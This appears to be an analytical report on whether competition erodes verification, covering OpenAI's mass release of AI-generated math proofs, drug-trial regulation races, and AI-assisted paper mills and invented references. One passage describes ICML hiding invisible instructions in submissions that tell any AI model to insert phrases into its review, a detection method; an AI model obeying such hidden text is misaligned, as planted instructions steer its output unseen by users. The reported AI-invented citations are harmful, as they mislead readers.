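On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. Most came from a fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

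About 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group had one main result, about 216 main results had no formal proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 papers, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

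The three withdrawn papers made up 0.4% of the release, and the 17 withdrawn or revised made up 2.4%. These figures cover only problems found in the first days, so the true share with errors is probably higher. In late November, Infobae still mentioned only three withdrawals and gave no later count of errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious.

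Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have given specialists a smaller, more reliable set to read while OpenAI worked on the rest.

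Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, readers can't tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts either, and that Sutherland told Scientific American the company's claims about solving problems with a single agent remain unverified until others can use the model.

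In some ways, the October release was better than the August one. OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, and it keeps earlier versions of corrected papers public, so readers can see what changed. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better. But readers disagreed about the writing, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of it AI slop.

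### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published the AI's output for two of them, an extension of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating a needle in a small space and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. The third was about the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the problem requires proving that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense as exact mathematics, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists, and kept its 1,147-page written proof private while five physicists examined it.

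Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's timetable, in which the company's models produced the written proof on 9 September and completed the formal one 37 days later, on 16 October. OpenAI said it had postponed the release until the formal proof was ready. That autumn, Alpöge and another mathematician, Ethan Sussman, were also working on Yang–Mills theory and posting their drafts publicly. OpenAI therefore accepted some risk of being beaten to the result to finish a check, though it may not have thought they were close.

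The physicists, led by David Gross, said they wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. Their private review looks like a return to expert checking before publication, but OpenAI had already publicised the claim, and nobody else could test it until the proof was released. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping its announcement private as well.

On 10 November, the physicists said they were satisfied and released the formal proof, which runs to about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the proof's main statement matched the problem. Lean cannot do this check. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

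Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, disputes that the statement answers the question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence". Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but doesn't establish enough about that limit. A commenter on Woit's earlier post warns that the limit could be a theory in which particles never interact. Woit says OpenAI proved only weak existence, so it has not solved even the first part of the problem.

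Jaffe was one of the five physicists, which counts against Woit's reading. Witten called the result a "very important milestone", but a result can be a milestone without meeting the official conditions. Rechecking the formal proof can't resolve this disagreement, which is about which theorem the problem requires.

Late in November, the physicists released the 1,147 pages after what they called "a good deal of controversy". They defended the delay, saying they felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. The manuscript also covers two further theories, one of which OpenAI had presented as a completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls that description fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. He also calls the physicists'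 assessments of both theories highly incomplete. OpenAI had announced the broadest claims a month before outsiders could examine them, and the physicists had still not finished reviewing them when the text appeared.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's October release was the largest public display of AI research mathematics so far, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so there is less to compare at other companies. Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had found weaknesses in cryptography. Willison (2026) notes that this work cost $100,000 in computing and quotes from its prompts. OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at about $2,000, but Willison points out that it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success, so Anthropic's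 figure gives a better idea here of what such research costs.

Alpöge's papers are little evidence of Anthropic's practices, because the company had no part in them. He and his Navier–Stokes rivals at OpenAI both used formal proofs, but he and Sussman handled Yang–Mills differently from OpenAI, posting unfinished work where anyone could criticise it. Woit approves of this openness but considers their draft of the four-dimensional case useless, because it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

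Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Google has also reported advances in mathematics. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its problems have known answers, so the results are much easier to check than open research results. Hassabis's 2025 criticism of OpenAI may have been fair, but it is not evidence that his own company checks its claims more carefully.

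### Which checks changed, and why

The table compares OpenAI's main releases of 2026.

| Release | Formal proof | Expert review before announcement | Written proof published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | None reported | Yes | With the announcement |
| Ten results, August | All ten | None reported | With the announcement |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Yes | None reported | Soon after a press call |
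| 372 groups, October | About 42% of main results | None reported | With the announcement |
| Yang–Mills, October | Yes | Finished two weeks later | A month later |

OpenAI mostly stopped waiting for independent review before releasing results. It also published proofs that specialists could barely read, and in August it announced results without giving earlier work enough credit. However, it added formal proofs to its most prominent results. A formal proof checks only whether a theorem is true, but it does so more strictly than a referee, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem. Most of the October results had neither a formal proof nor a referee's review, so they were less well verified.

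Competition influenced the Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI itself said that a rumour about rivals prompted the effort. The best evidence that rivalry also made someone publish too early is Buckmaster's statement that pressure had forced him to release papers he wasn't happy with. His papers still had formal proofs, so he apparently cut back on polish rather than checking. His complaints about OpenAI's conduct and the claim that OpenAI copied the pair's approach remain allegations.

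It is harder to show that competition made OpenAI drop expert review. The company had already relied on formal proofs alone in August, when no rival is known to have been close to any of the ten results. There is also no sign that OpenAI rushed the October manuscripts because a particular rival was about to solve the same problems. After OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, mathematicians complained that they could not see the proofs. OpenAI's new advisory group had also urged laboratories to publish promptly.

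OpenAI may be competing mainly for a reputation for having the best AI rather than for priority on particular theorems. It said it would not claim the Millennium Prize for Navier–Stokes and that its goal was to report on the progress of its models. A company seeking such a reputation has a reason to announce quickly even when nobody else is working on the same problem. A false solution to Navier–Stokes would also damage that reputation far more than an error in one of 722 manuscripts, which is consistent with OpenAI's greater care with its most prominent results.

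## How states compete on the speed of drug trials and approvals

A company usually needs a government's permission to test a drug on people. Governments want these trials because they bring jobs, investment and early access to treatments, and a company can take its trial to another country. In 2025 and 2026, China and the United States both changed their rules for starting trials, and American officials cited China's success as a reason.

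Much of the competition is over Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, which are usually small and mainly examine safety. A government can attract these trials by shortening the wait while the same officials examine the same evidence. It can also relax verification, either by handing the check to someone else or by asking for less evidence. A shorter wait leaves the requirements for the company unchanged, though reviewers may check less well if they have to hurry.

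### Who runs the trials

*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for early trials, reports that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. In 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, or 39% of the world total. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counts trials that started and puts China's share at 29% in 2023, up from 8% in 2013. Neither count shows how large or well run the trials were.

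HHS also says global companies spent over $137 billion on licences for Chinese drugs in 2025. An opinion article in BioSpace, a trade publication, gives nearly the same figure but calls it "potential value". That is a weaker claim, because companies usually pay most of a licence's price only if the drug succeeds.

Quick approval explains only part of China's success in attracting trials. According to MERICS, regulatory approval often takes longer in China than in Europe, but large public hospitals there find patients faster and at lower cost. A law firm's article on Mondaq, citing the FDA, reports that Chinese sites can enrol patients two to three times as fast as American ones. A country that lowers its requirements to win trials back could therefore give up some safety without removing the main reason companies left.

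### China's faster reviews

Since 2019, a company in China has been able to start a drug trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. By 2025 the average review took about 50 working days, according to CCFDIE's official *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025). The regulator had begun testing a 30-working-day limit in July 2024. Covington's *China Implementing Pilot Work Program for Expedited Clinical Trial Review and Approval* (2024) notes that this pilot covered only drugs new to the world and excluded vaccines and cell and gene therapies. In September 2025 the regulator made the 30-day route permanent.

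Sources differ on whether the limit has since fallen again. The South Korean journalist 박 (Park) wrote that China would cut it to 20 days from May 2026. New drug regulations took effect that month, but the 20-working-day limit on trial decisions in the State Council's *中华人民共和国药品管理法实施条例* (2026) applies to changing the sponsor, the organisation responsible for an approved trial. No article sets such a limit for a new trial. The limit is therefore still 60 working days for most applications and 30 for eligible drugs whose developers ask for the faster route.

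Eligible drugs include those the government supports as national priorities, some for children or rare diseases, and some being developed in several countries at once. The company must promise to sign up its first Chinese participant within 12 weeks. CCFDIE says the technical standards are unchanged. It expects the doctors leading a trial to review the plan before the company applies, and ethics committees to watch for risks throughout. By this account, the reform only shortens the wait, but the account comes from the Chinese authorities, and reviewers now have half as long to do the same work.

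Thirty working days is about six weeks, still longer than the 30 calendar days the FDA takes. In this respect, China has been catching up with the United States rather than offering a shorter wait.

It is also doubtful that rivalry prompted the change. TMTPost's *China Accelerates Innovative Drug Approvals to Counter U.S. Sanctions* notes that the regulator announced the 30-day rule less than 48 hours after reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese drugmakers. But the pilot was already 14 months old, and Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025) had described a draft of the rule two months earlier. The threat of sanctions may have affected when the rule was announced, but it can't have prompted the policy.

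China relies less on national regulators to check trials of some advanced treatments. HHS says researchers there can start their own trials of cell and gene therapies, "with some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". A separate decree, in force since 1 May 2026, covers new biomedical technologies. According to Xinhua's *《生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例》公布*, researchers need laboratory evidence and must pass an academic and an ethics review before filing the study with the national health authority, which assesses it and can stop it. Academic and ethics reviewers thus make the main decision before the first patient takes part, but hospitals can't use the technology in ordinary care until the national authority approves it.

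The May drug regulations also provide for conditional approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug before its evidence is complete. This provision may not be new, since Morgan Lewis' *Navigating China’s New 2026 Implementing Regulations of the Drug Administration Law* (2026) describes the regulations as bringing together rules that had been scattered across many documents.

Chinese regulators approved 59 new drugs from domestic companies in 2025, up from 34 in 2023, according to 박. The FDA approved 29 from American companies in 2025, up from 25. These counts can't show whether Chinese standards fell, because better research would also produce more approvals.

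China has tightened its checks in one respect. China Daily's *China bolsters integrity of clinical trials* reports that a revised guideline calls for stronger ethics review and better procedures for obtaining consent. The regulator cited the rapid growth in Chinese trials and the global drug industry's demand for higher standards. A country that wants foreign regulators to accept its data has a reason to make its trials more trustworthy, as one would expect from the California effect.

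### Australia's notification scheme

In 1991, long before China became a rival, Australia moved the check on most trials from its national regulator to ethics committees. A company there can start a trial of this kind once an ethics committee approves the plan and the company notifies the regulator, which, according to Mondaq, doesn't review the study data beforehand. The committee can ask experts to examine the laboratory evidence, so how thorough the check is depends largely on the committee.

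Drug trials can start quickly in Australia. HHS reports that a trial can begin within 70 days of the company submitting its final plan, while Mondaq gives five to six weeks before the first dose. Australia also offers a 43.5% tax rebate on research spending, which attracts companies without changing the checks on trials.

Companies often see Australia and China as faster and more flexible places for first trials, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). Members of the House of Representatives have asked the FDA to study a pilot based on the Australian scheme, and the physician's article in BioSpace calls for notification for selected first trials, with full safety review before later ones. The best test would be to compare serious injuries in Australian first trials with those in similar trials where a regulator had reviewed the data.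 If there were no difference, the regulator's review would probably be adding little.

### Operation TrialBlazer

HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in an HHS press release that "we have built a system that drives too much clinical research overseas". Kyle Diamantas, then the FDA's acting commissioner, said that the loss of Phase 1 trials was delaying opportunities for American patients and weakening the country's leadership (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

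Most of the time needed to start a drug trial is spent outside the FDA's formal review. HHS found that companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to applying for a trial. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations can then add up to 13 months. The FDA's 30-day review would make up less than 4% of the total for a company that took the average time before applying and the maximum afterwards.

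HHS therefore wants to cut the work that companies do before they apply. It says the FDA has explained its requirements badly, so companies collect evidence that the FDA doesn't require. For example, some show that a drug stays stable for more than six months, when the FDA only needs to know that it will last as long as the trial. Clearer instructions wouldn't relax any requirement, because this extra evidence was never required, and HHS expects them to save 6 to 12 months.

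The plan lowers the evidence required from animal studies. Companies have usually tested the most common type of drug on two animal species before giving it to people. The FDA now says that one species, or a method without animals, may be enough in certain cases. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it issued three draft guidance documents on reducing animal studies. HHS argues that some of these studies do little to predict the danger to people, or repeat what researchers already know about similar drugs. If so, skipping them adds almost no risk for patients. The risk is greater for a drug that works in an unfamiliar way, and HHS says the FDA will take this into account.

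The plan also includes the one-trial default for approving drugs, which lowers the evidence required at the other end of development.

The FDA is also considering a rule that would require a single ethics committee to review a trial run at several hospitals. Currently, each hospital may have its own committee review the same plan. A single review would save time, but fewer people would look for problems. The loss may be small, since the US government already requires a single review for most of the research it funds.

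### The pilot and the fee cut

Under the FDA's proposed pilot for first trials in people, outside institutions, such as university hospitals and companies that run trials for drugmakers, would help a drugmaker prepare its application and give written advice on each part. The FDA would comment on the parts as they arrived, instead of waiting for the whole application. The pilot would shorten the wait, but the FDA would formally keep control of the review, including its 30-day length and the power to stop a trial.

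Some of the checking could still shift in practice from the FDA to outside institutions. The FDA wants its reviewers to concentrate on the parts of an application that most need their attention, so they might look less closely at whatever an outside institution had already praised. That institution would have helped prepare the application, and if it were a company that makes its money running trials, it would have an interest in seeing this one begin. The FDA could measure the problem by having some reviewers examine a random sample of applications without seeing the institution's advice.

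The FDA has also proposed cutting the fee for a new drug application by half, or about $2.3 million, if the drug had a US-based Phase 1 trial that began after 1 October 2027, according to the BioSpace article. This would reward companies for running early trials in the US without changing the evidence required for approval. But the reward is small and comes years after the trial. If one in ten drugs entering Phase 1 reached an application (an illustrative figure), the expected saving would be only $230,000 per drug. The same article cites estimates that Phase 1 trials in China cost 30–40% less and finish about seven months sooner.

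The table shows what each change does to the check itself.

| Date | Change | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Australia lets ethics committees clear most trials | Moves the check |
| 2019 | China allows trials if the regulator doesn't object within 60 working days | Shortens the wait |
| September 2025 | China offers eligible drugs a 30-working-day review | Shortens the wait |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | US draft guidance reduces animal studies for some drugs | Lowers the evidence required |
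| May 2026 | China has academic and ethics reviewers clear studies of new biomedical technologies | Leaves the first check to other bodies |
| June 2026 | US clarifies the data needed for first trials | Shortens the wait |
| June 2026 | US draft guidance makes one pivotal trial the default | Lowers the evidence required |
| June 2026 | US proposes a pilot with outside advisers | Shortens the wait, if the FDA still reviews as carefully |
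| From October 2027, if adopted | US halves the application fee after a US-based Phase 1 trial | None |

The United States fears losing to China, and on this evidence it has done more than China to lower the evidence required for new drugs. That doesn't prove that competition caused the change. Prasad and Makary had argued for the one-trial default on other grounds, and people objected to animal testing long before they worried about Chinese trials. Competition may have helped such proposals win political support.

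Other countries are also under pressure. Lee Seung-kyu of the Korea Biotechnology Industry Organization told 박 that Japan, India and Thailand were loosening their rules too, and that South Korean companies might take their trials abroad. *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'* (Wu, 2026) reports that an American industry group responded to China's new five-year biotechnology plan with seven requests of its own, including faster drug development. Industry groups benefit from lighter rules even without a foreign rival, so their warnings are weak evidence that a country must loosen its rules to match one. If every country loosened its rules equally, none would gain a larger share of the trials.

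### Refusing a rival's data

A country can compete by refusing to accept data from trials run in rival countries, which makes those countries' rules less attractive to drug companies. A company that runs its first trial in China or Australia can generally use the results to support an American application, according to Mondaq. This makes regulatory arbitrage profitable, because the company can start where the rules are easiest and still sell in the world's largest drug market.

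The House report on the FDA's 2027 budget proposes limiting the agency's use of trial data from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when companies apply to test drugs on people. The National Law Review notes that the proposal is not in the text of the bill and that Congress has not enacted it. The same House report also calls on the FDA to require less before first trials and to study the Australian scheme, so the proposal reflects an objection to Chinese trials in particular rather than to lighter checks in general.

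The FDA's own measures are narrower. In June 2025 it stopped clearing trials that would send American patients' living cells to China for genetic engineering. It has also said it will scrutinise early data from foreign trials that it can't inspect, according to the BioSpace article.

The FDA's ability to inspect a trial is a better test of its data than the country where it was run. If the FDA can't examine a trial's records, it has good reason to doubt the results wherever the trial took place. The House proposal would exclude even a well-run Chinese trial that the FDA had inspected, but it wouldn't affect a poorly run trial in another country. It would also give Chinese hospitals no reason to improve, since their data would be excluded regardless. A rule based on inspection would reward them for opening their records.

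Refusing good data also has drawbacks. The National Law Review suggests that companies might have to repeat a trial in another country or add patients from elsewhere. More volunteers would then take an experimental drug to answer a question already settled. The BioSpace article warns that companies might move the work to Europe instead, leaving American patients to wait. China's own regulations let companies use foreign data that meets Chinese standards.

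### Russia's early approval of Sputnik V

Russia went further than any of these reforms when it approved a Covid-19 vaccine before the large trial that would show whether it worked. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, had tested the vaccine on 76 volunteers, with no comparison group. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval on 11 August 2020, and the large trial began the following month. The vaccine's name, Sputnik V, recalled the Soviet satellite that had beaten the United States into space in 1957.

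The gamble appeared to succeed. In February 2021, Denis Logunov and colleagues at the institute published interim results in *The Lancet*. Of 14,964 people who received the vaccine, 16 later caught Covid-19, compared with 62 of the 4,902 who received a placebo, a reduction in risk of about 92%. Enrico Bucci and other outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and asked for the underlying data, so the exact result is less certain.

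Russia gained worldwide attention and could present itself as the winner of the race. About 70 countries eventually authorised its vaccine, many of them after the interim results. But although Russia approved its vaccine almost four months before Britain approved one, most Russians could not have been vaccinated much sooner than people in Britain. Russia gave some doses to high-risk groups in the autumn, but Moscow didn't open its mass vaccination clinics until 5 December, partly because production grew slowly. Britain began vaccinating the public three days later, with a vaccine that had already passed a large trial.

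It's harder to say what Russia lost. The World Health Organization and the European Union's drug regulator never approved Sputnik V, which kept it out of some of the most valuable markets. They had concerns about manufacturing and incomplete data, so the early approval was not the only obstacle and may not have been the main one. In a February 2021 Levada Center poll, 62% of Russians said they didn't want the vaccine. Some might have refused any vaccine, but approving this one before the large trial gave them another reason to doubt it.

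Few countries followed Russia in approving a vaccine before a large trial. Russia approved a second vaccine, EpiVacCorona, in October 2020, also before a large trial. India authorised Covaxin in January 2021 before its large trial had produced efficacy results, though there is little sign that it was copying Russia. China had started giving experimental vaccines to selected groups in July 2020, before Putin's announcement. American and European regulators waited for results from large trials, and leading Western vaccine makers publicly pledged to do the same. Those companies had little to gain from copying Russia while their largest customers insisted on a trial. Russia's decision therefore did not start a general race to skip large trials, even during an emergency.

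### The part played by AI-designed drugs

Officials barely mention AI-designed drugs when they explain these reforms. HHS cites concerns about lost trials, investment and national security, and it mentions AI mainly as a tool for running trials, improving manufacturing and predicting drug safety. CCFDIE cites patients' needs and China's growing research capacity. Its list of drugs eligible for the 30-day review has no category for AI-designed drugs, and neither do China's new drug regulations.

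None of the Chinese, Australian or American reforms lowers the requirements for a drug because AI designed it. Companies can use the faster routes for AI-designed drugs on the same terms as for any other drug.

AI could still change what counts as enough evidence. A US programme called CATALYST is developing computer models to predict a drug's effects on the body before anyone takes it, partly to reduce animal testing. If the FDA accepted such a prediction in place of an animal study, AI would be doing part of the checking, whether or not it had designed the drug. That would weaken verification if the model missed dangers that the animal study would have caught, but it could also strengthen it, because animals often react differently from people. Researchers could find out by having the model predict the effects of drugs that companies have already tested in people but that were not in its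 training data, then comparing its errors with those of the animal studies.

If AI helps companies design many more promising drugs, more drugs will be waiting for a first trial, and countries will have more to gain from letting trials start quickly. They could shorten the wait without requiring less evidence by hiring reviewers and building trial sites. But that takes money, and dropping a requirement costs a government almost nothing at first.

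## Which actors would relax verification first

Researchers, journals and companies can save time by dropping a check, just as governments can, and most of them need less political agreement than a government does. The race between two laboratories suggests four tests for judging who would drop checks first.

### Four tests

In that race, an error cost a laboratory nothing unless someone exposed it, and then it cost P. Some errors also hurt the person who made them even if nobody else finds out, as when a firm loses money by trading on a false result. If H is that loss, skipping pays whenever

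(error rate) × (chance of exposure × P + H) < ½ × (first prize − second prize).

Three of the tests come from this formula, and the fourth concerns gatekeepers, whom the original race left out:

- How much does the actor gain by being first? A bigger gap between the prizes makes skipping more tempting.
- How likely is an error to surface, and will people trace it to the actor? If they won't, P has no effect, however large it is.
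- Who bears the harm? If it all falls on other people, H is zero.
- Can anyone refuse the finding?

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses unchecked findings with probability b, and a laboratory whose finding is refused comes second. Against a rival that checks, a laboratory expects 100 − 80b before penalties if it skips checking, and 60 if it checks. Refusing half of all unchecked findings therefore removes the whole gain from skipping, even if nobody penalises errors.

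The table applies the tests to seven kinds of actor. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Actor | Gain from being first | Chance that an error is traced | Who bears the harm | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Large: jobs, grants, credit | Low for ordinary papers | Mostly readers | Editors, though authors can try elsewhere |
| Journals and conferences | Small, but some earn more from volume | Moderate | Readers, and the venue's own reviewers | Indexes, libraries and authors |
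| AI laboratories | Large: reputation and investment | High for famous results, low for minor ones | Mostly readers | Nobody before the announcement |
| Start-ups | Very large: second place may mean closure | Low until customers test the product | Investors and customers | Investors, buyers and some regulators |
| Drug companies | Large: sales | Moderate, but slow | Patients, and the company if they sue | Regulators |
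| Regulators | Small and indirect | High for striking injuries, low for useless drugs | Patients | Legislatures and courts |
| Private users of findings | Large: a lead that rivals can't see | Very low | Sometimes the user, sometimes others | Usually nobody outside |

### Researchers who can write faster

Individual researchers do badly on most of the tests, and AI has made it easier for them to publish more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for statistical signs of AI writing in the abstracts of preprints posted up to June 2024. They compared the change in authors' output after their first paper with these signs to the change among similar authors who showed no signs of using AI. Adopting AI was associated with a rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social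 sciences.

Writing more papers doesn't necessarily mean checking them less. Some of the gain probably came from easier writing in English, since the largest increases (43–89%) were among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that they haven't shown that using AI caused the increase. A researcher who is about to write several papers may be more likely to start using AI.

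Their evidence on quality is narrower. Achim cited their finding that polished writing stops being a reliable sign of quality once AI has helped with it, and reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern. This shows that editors have lost a quick way to spot good work, but it doesn't establish that the average paper got worse.

Invented references are better evidence of skipped checks, because an author can usually look up a reference in a minute or two. AI models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real titles. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since AI writing tools became common. They estimated that papers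 in four large collections would contain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of fraudsters can't explain the increase. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, but by 2025 they had caught up. Inexperience may explain the mistakes just as well as competition does.

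The authors also had little reason to fear exposure. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a separate audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The audit could not establish that AI had produced all of them, since paper mills, which sell ready-made articles to people who need publications, also invent references.

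### Papers made to a formula

A more serious problem is a paper that cites real references but reports a false finding. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, examined papers that linked a single factor to a disease using free data from NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey. They found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Software can extract the data and test one combination after another until something looks significant.

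Twenty-eight of the papers were about depression. Each reported a significant link with a factor such as vitamin C or an overactive bladder, without accounting for tests of other factors. When Suchak and colleagues adjusted the results for 28 tests, only 13 remained significant. The other 15 aren't necessarily false. Nobody knows how many tests the researchers ran, but if they ran many more than 28 and published only the successes, even the adjusted results are too favourable.

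*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in papers using 36 health data sources. For nine of the sources, the number of papers had grown much faster than earlier trends predicted. Those nine were used in a total of 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. Titles had also become more alike. Among papers using one US database of deaths and other health records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years. A count of papers can't show which ones are bad, and some of the growth must be legitimate.

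Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that AI agents can now produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, without a person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. They blame employers and funders who reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. These rewards make many unchecked papers worth more to a researcher than one checked paper, even when no rival is working on the same question.

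These problems have not yet changed science as a whole much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined vocabulary, the range of topics and links between papers, and found limited effects. It did not measure errors, so standards could still be falling rapidly in some areas of research.

### When a publisher earns more by accepting more

Journals can refuse unchecked work, but some lose revenue when they do. Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, charged authors a fee for each article it published. Many of its articles appeared in special issues run by guest editors, and paper mills used these issues to get large numbers of articles accepted.

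In October 2022 Wiley paused the special issues for about three months, which cost it $9 million in revenue in one quarter. In March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from its index, which many universities use to judge journals. Hindawi journals retracted more than 8,000 articles that year, most of the world's total. Wiley closed several of the journals, dropped the Hindawi name, and told investors it expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue over the financial year.

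Exposure hurt the publisher only after authors had paid their fees and the articles had entered the literature. Most of the articles were written before ChatGPT was released, so the case shows that income from volume can weaken checking even without easy access to AI writing tools.

Publishers don't always put income from volume first, however. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone after the findings about that survey became public. Both publishers charge authors, and Frontiers had published 22% of the papers in Suchak and colleagues' review. They gave up fees to protect their reputations, perhaps with Hindawi in mind. The rule also excludes sound studies. Barnett and Spick would prefer researchers to register their plans before getting the data, though they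 admit that paper mills could register thousands of plans.

### Conferences and arXiv become stricter

Machine learning conferences are a hard test for any verification requirement, because their authors use AI heavily and compete fiercely. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest, three to five experts reviewed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, still found 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, about 1% of the papers it scanned.

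Organisers responded by adding checks. In November 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) announced that it would reject papers that contained invented references or used AI extensively without disclosing it. Software flagged suspicious references but made many mistakes, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and rejected 779 for breaking various rules. For 2027, ICLR will allow authors only one paper that has no author qualified to serve as a reviewer, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section disclosing any use of AI.

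The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18%, as machine-written. They asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123. Their rule covers who wrote a paper, which is easier to check than whether its argument is sound.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using AI in 2025, as did several other venues surveyed in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In 2026 it loosened the rule, letting some reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, while others agreed to use none. The organisers tested whether the second group complied by hiding an instruction in each paper, invisible to a human reader, for any AI model to put two randomly chosen phrases in its review.

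*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. The check was easy to avoid and caught only people who pasted a whole paper into an AI model and copied out the answer, so the true number of violations was probably higher. These reviewers broke the rule even though the conference had assigned it only to people who said they would accept it. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that the reviews were bad.

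Preprint servers have also tightened their rules. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with clear signs that they didn't check what an AI model wrote, such as invented references or a leftover message from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) describes this as stronger enforcement of existing policies.

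Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban against thousands of papers a year. If it punishes only a few, authors will have little reason to change, he told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). But looking up references takes so little time that even rare punishment might be enough. Suppose an unchecked list has a 20% chance of containing an invented reference, arXiv bans 5% of the authors responsible, and a ban sets an author back the equivalent of 500 hours' work. An author who skips the check then loses five hours on average, which is more than most would need to look up the references.

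The same threat would be much less likely to make authors repeat an experiment that takes months. It might also encourage them to fix only what arXiv can detect. For example, a program that deletes invented references leaves the rest of the paper unchecked and removes a useful warning sign.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers at three language-technology conferences. It argues that honest mistakes call for better tools and corrections rather than punishment, because reviewers had accepted the papers for their substance.

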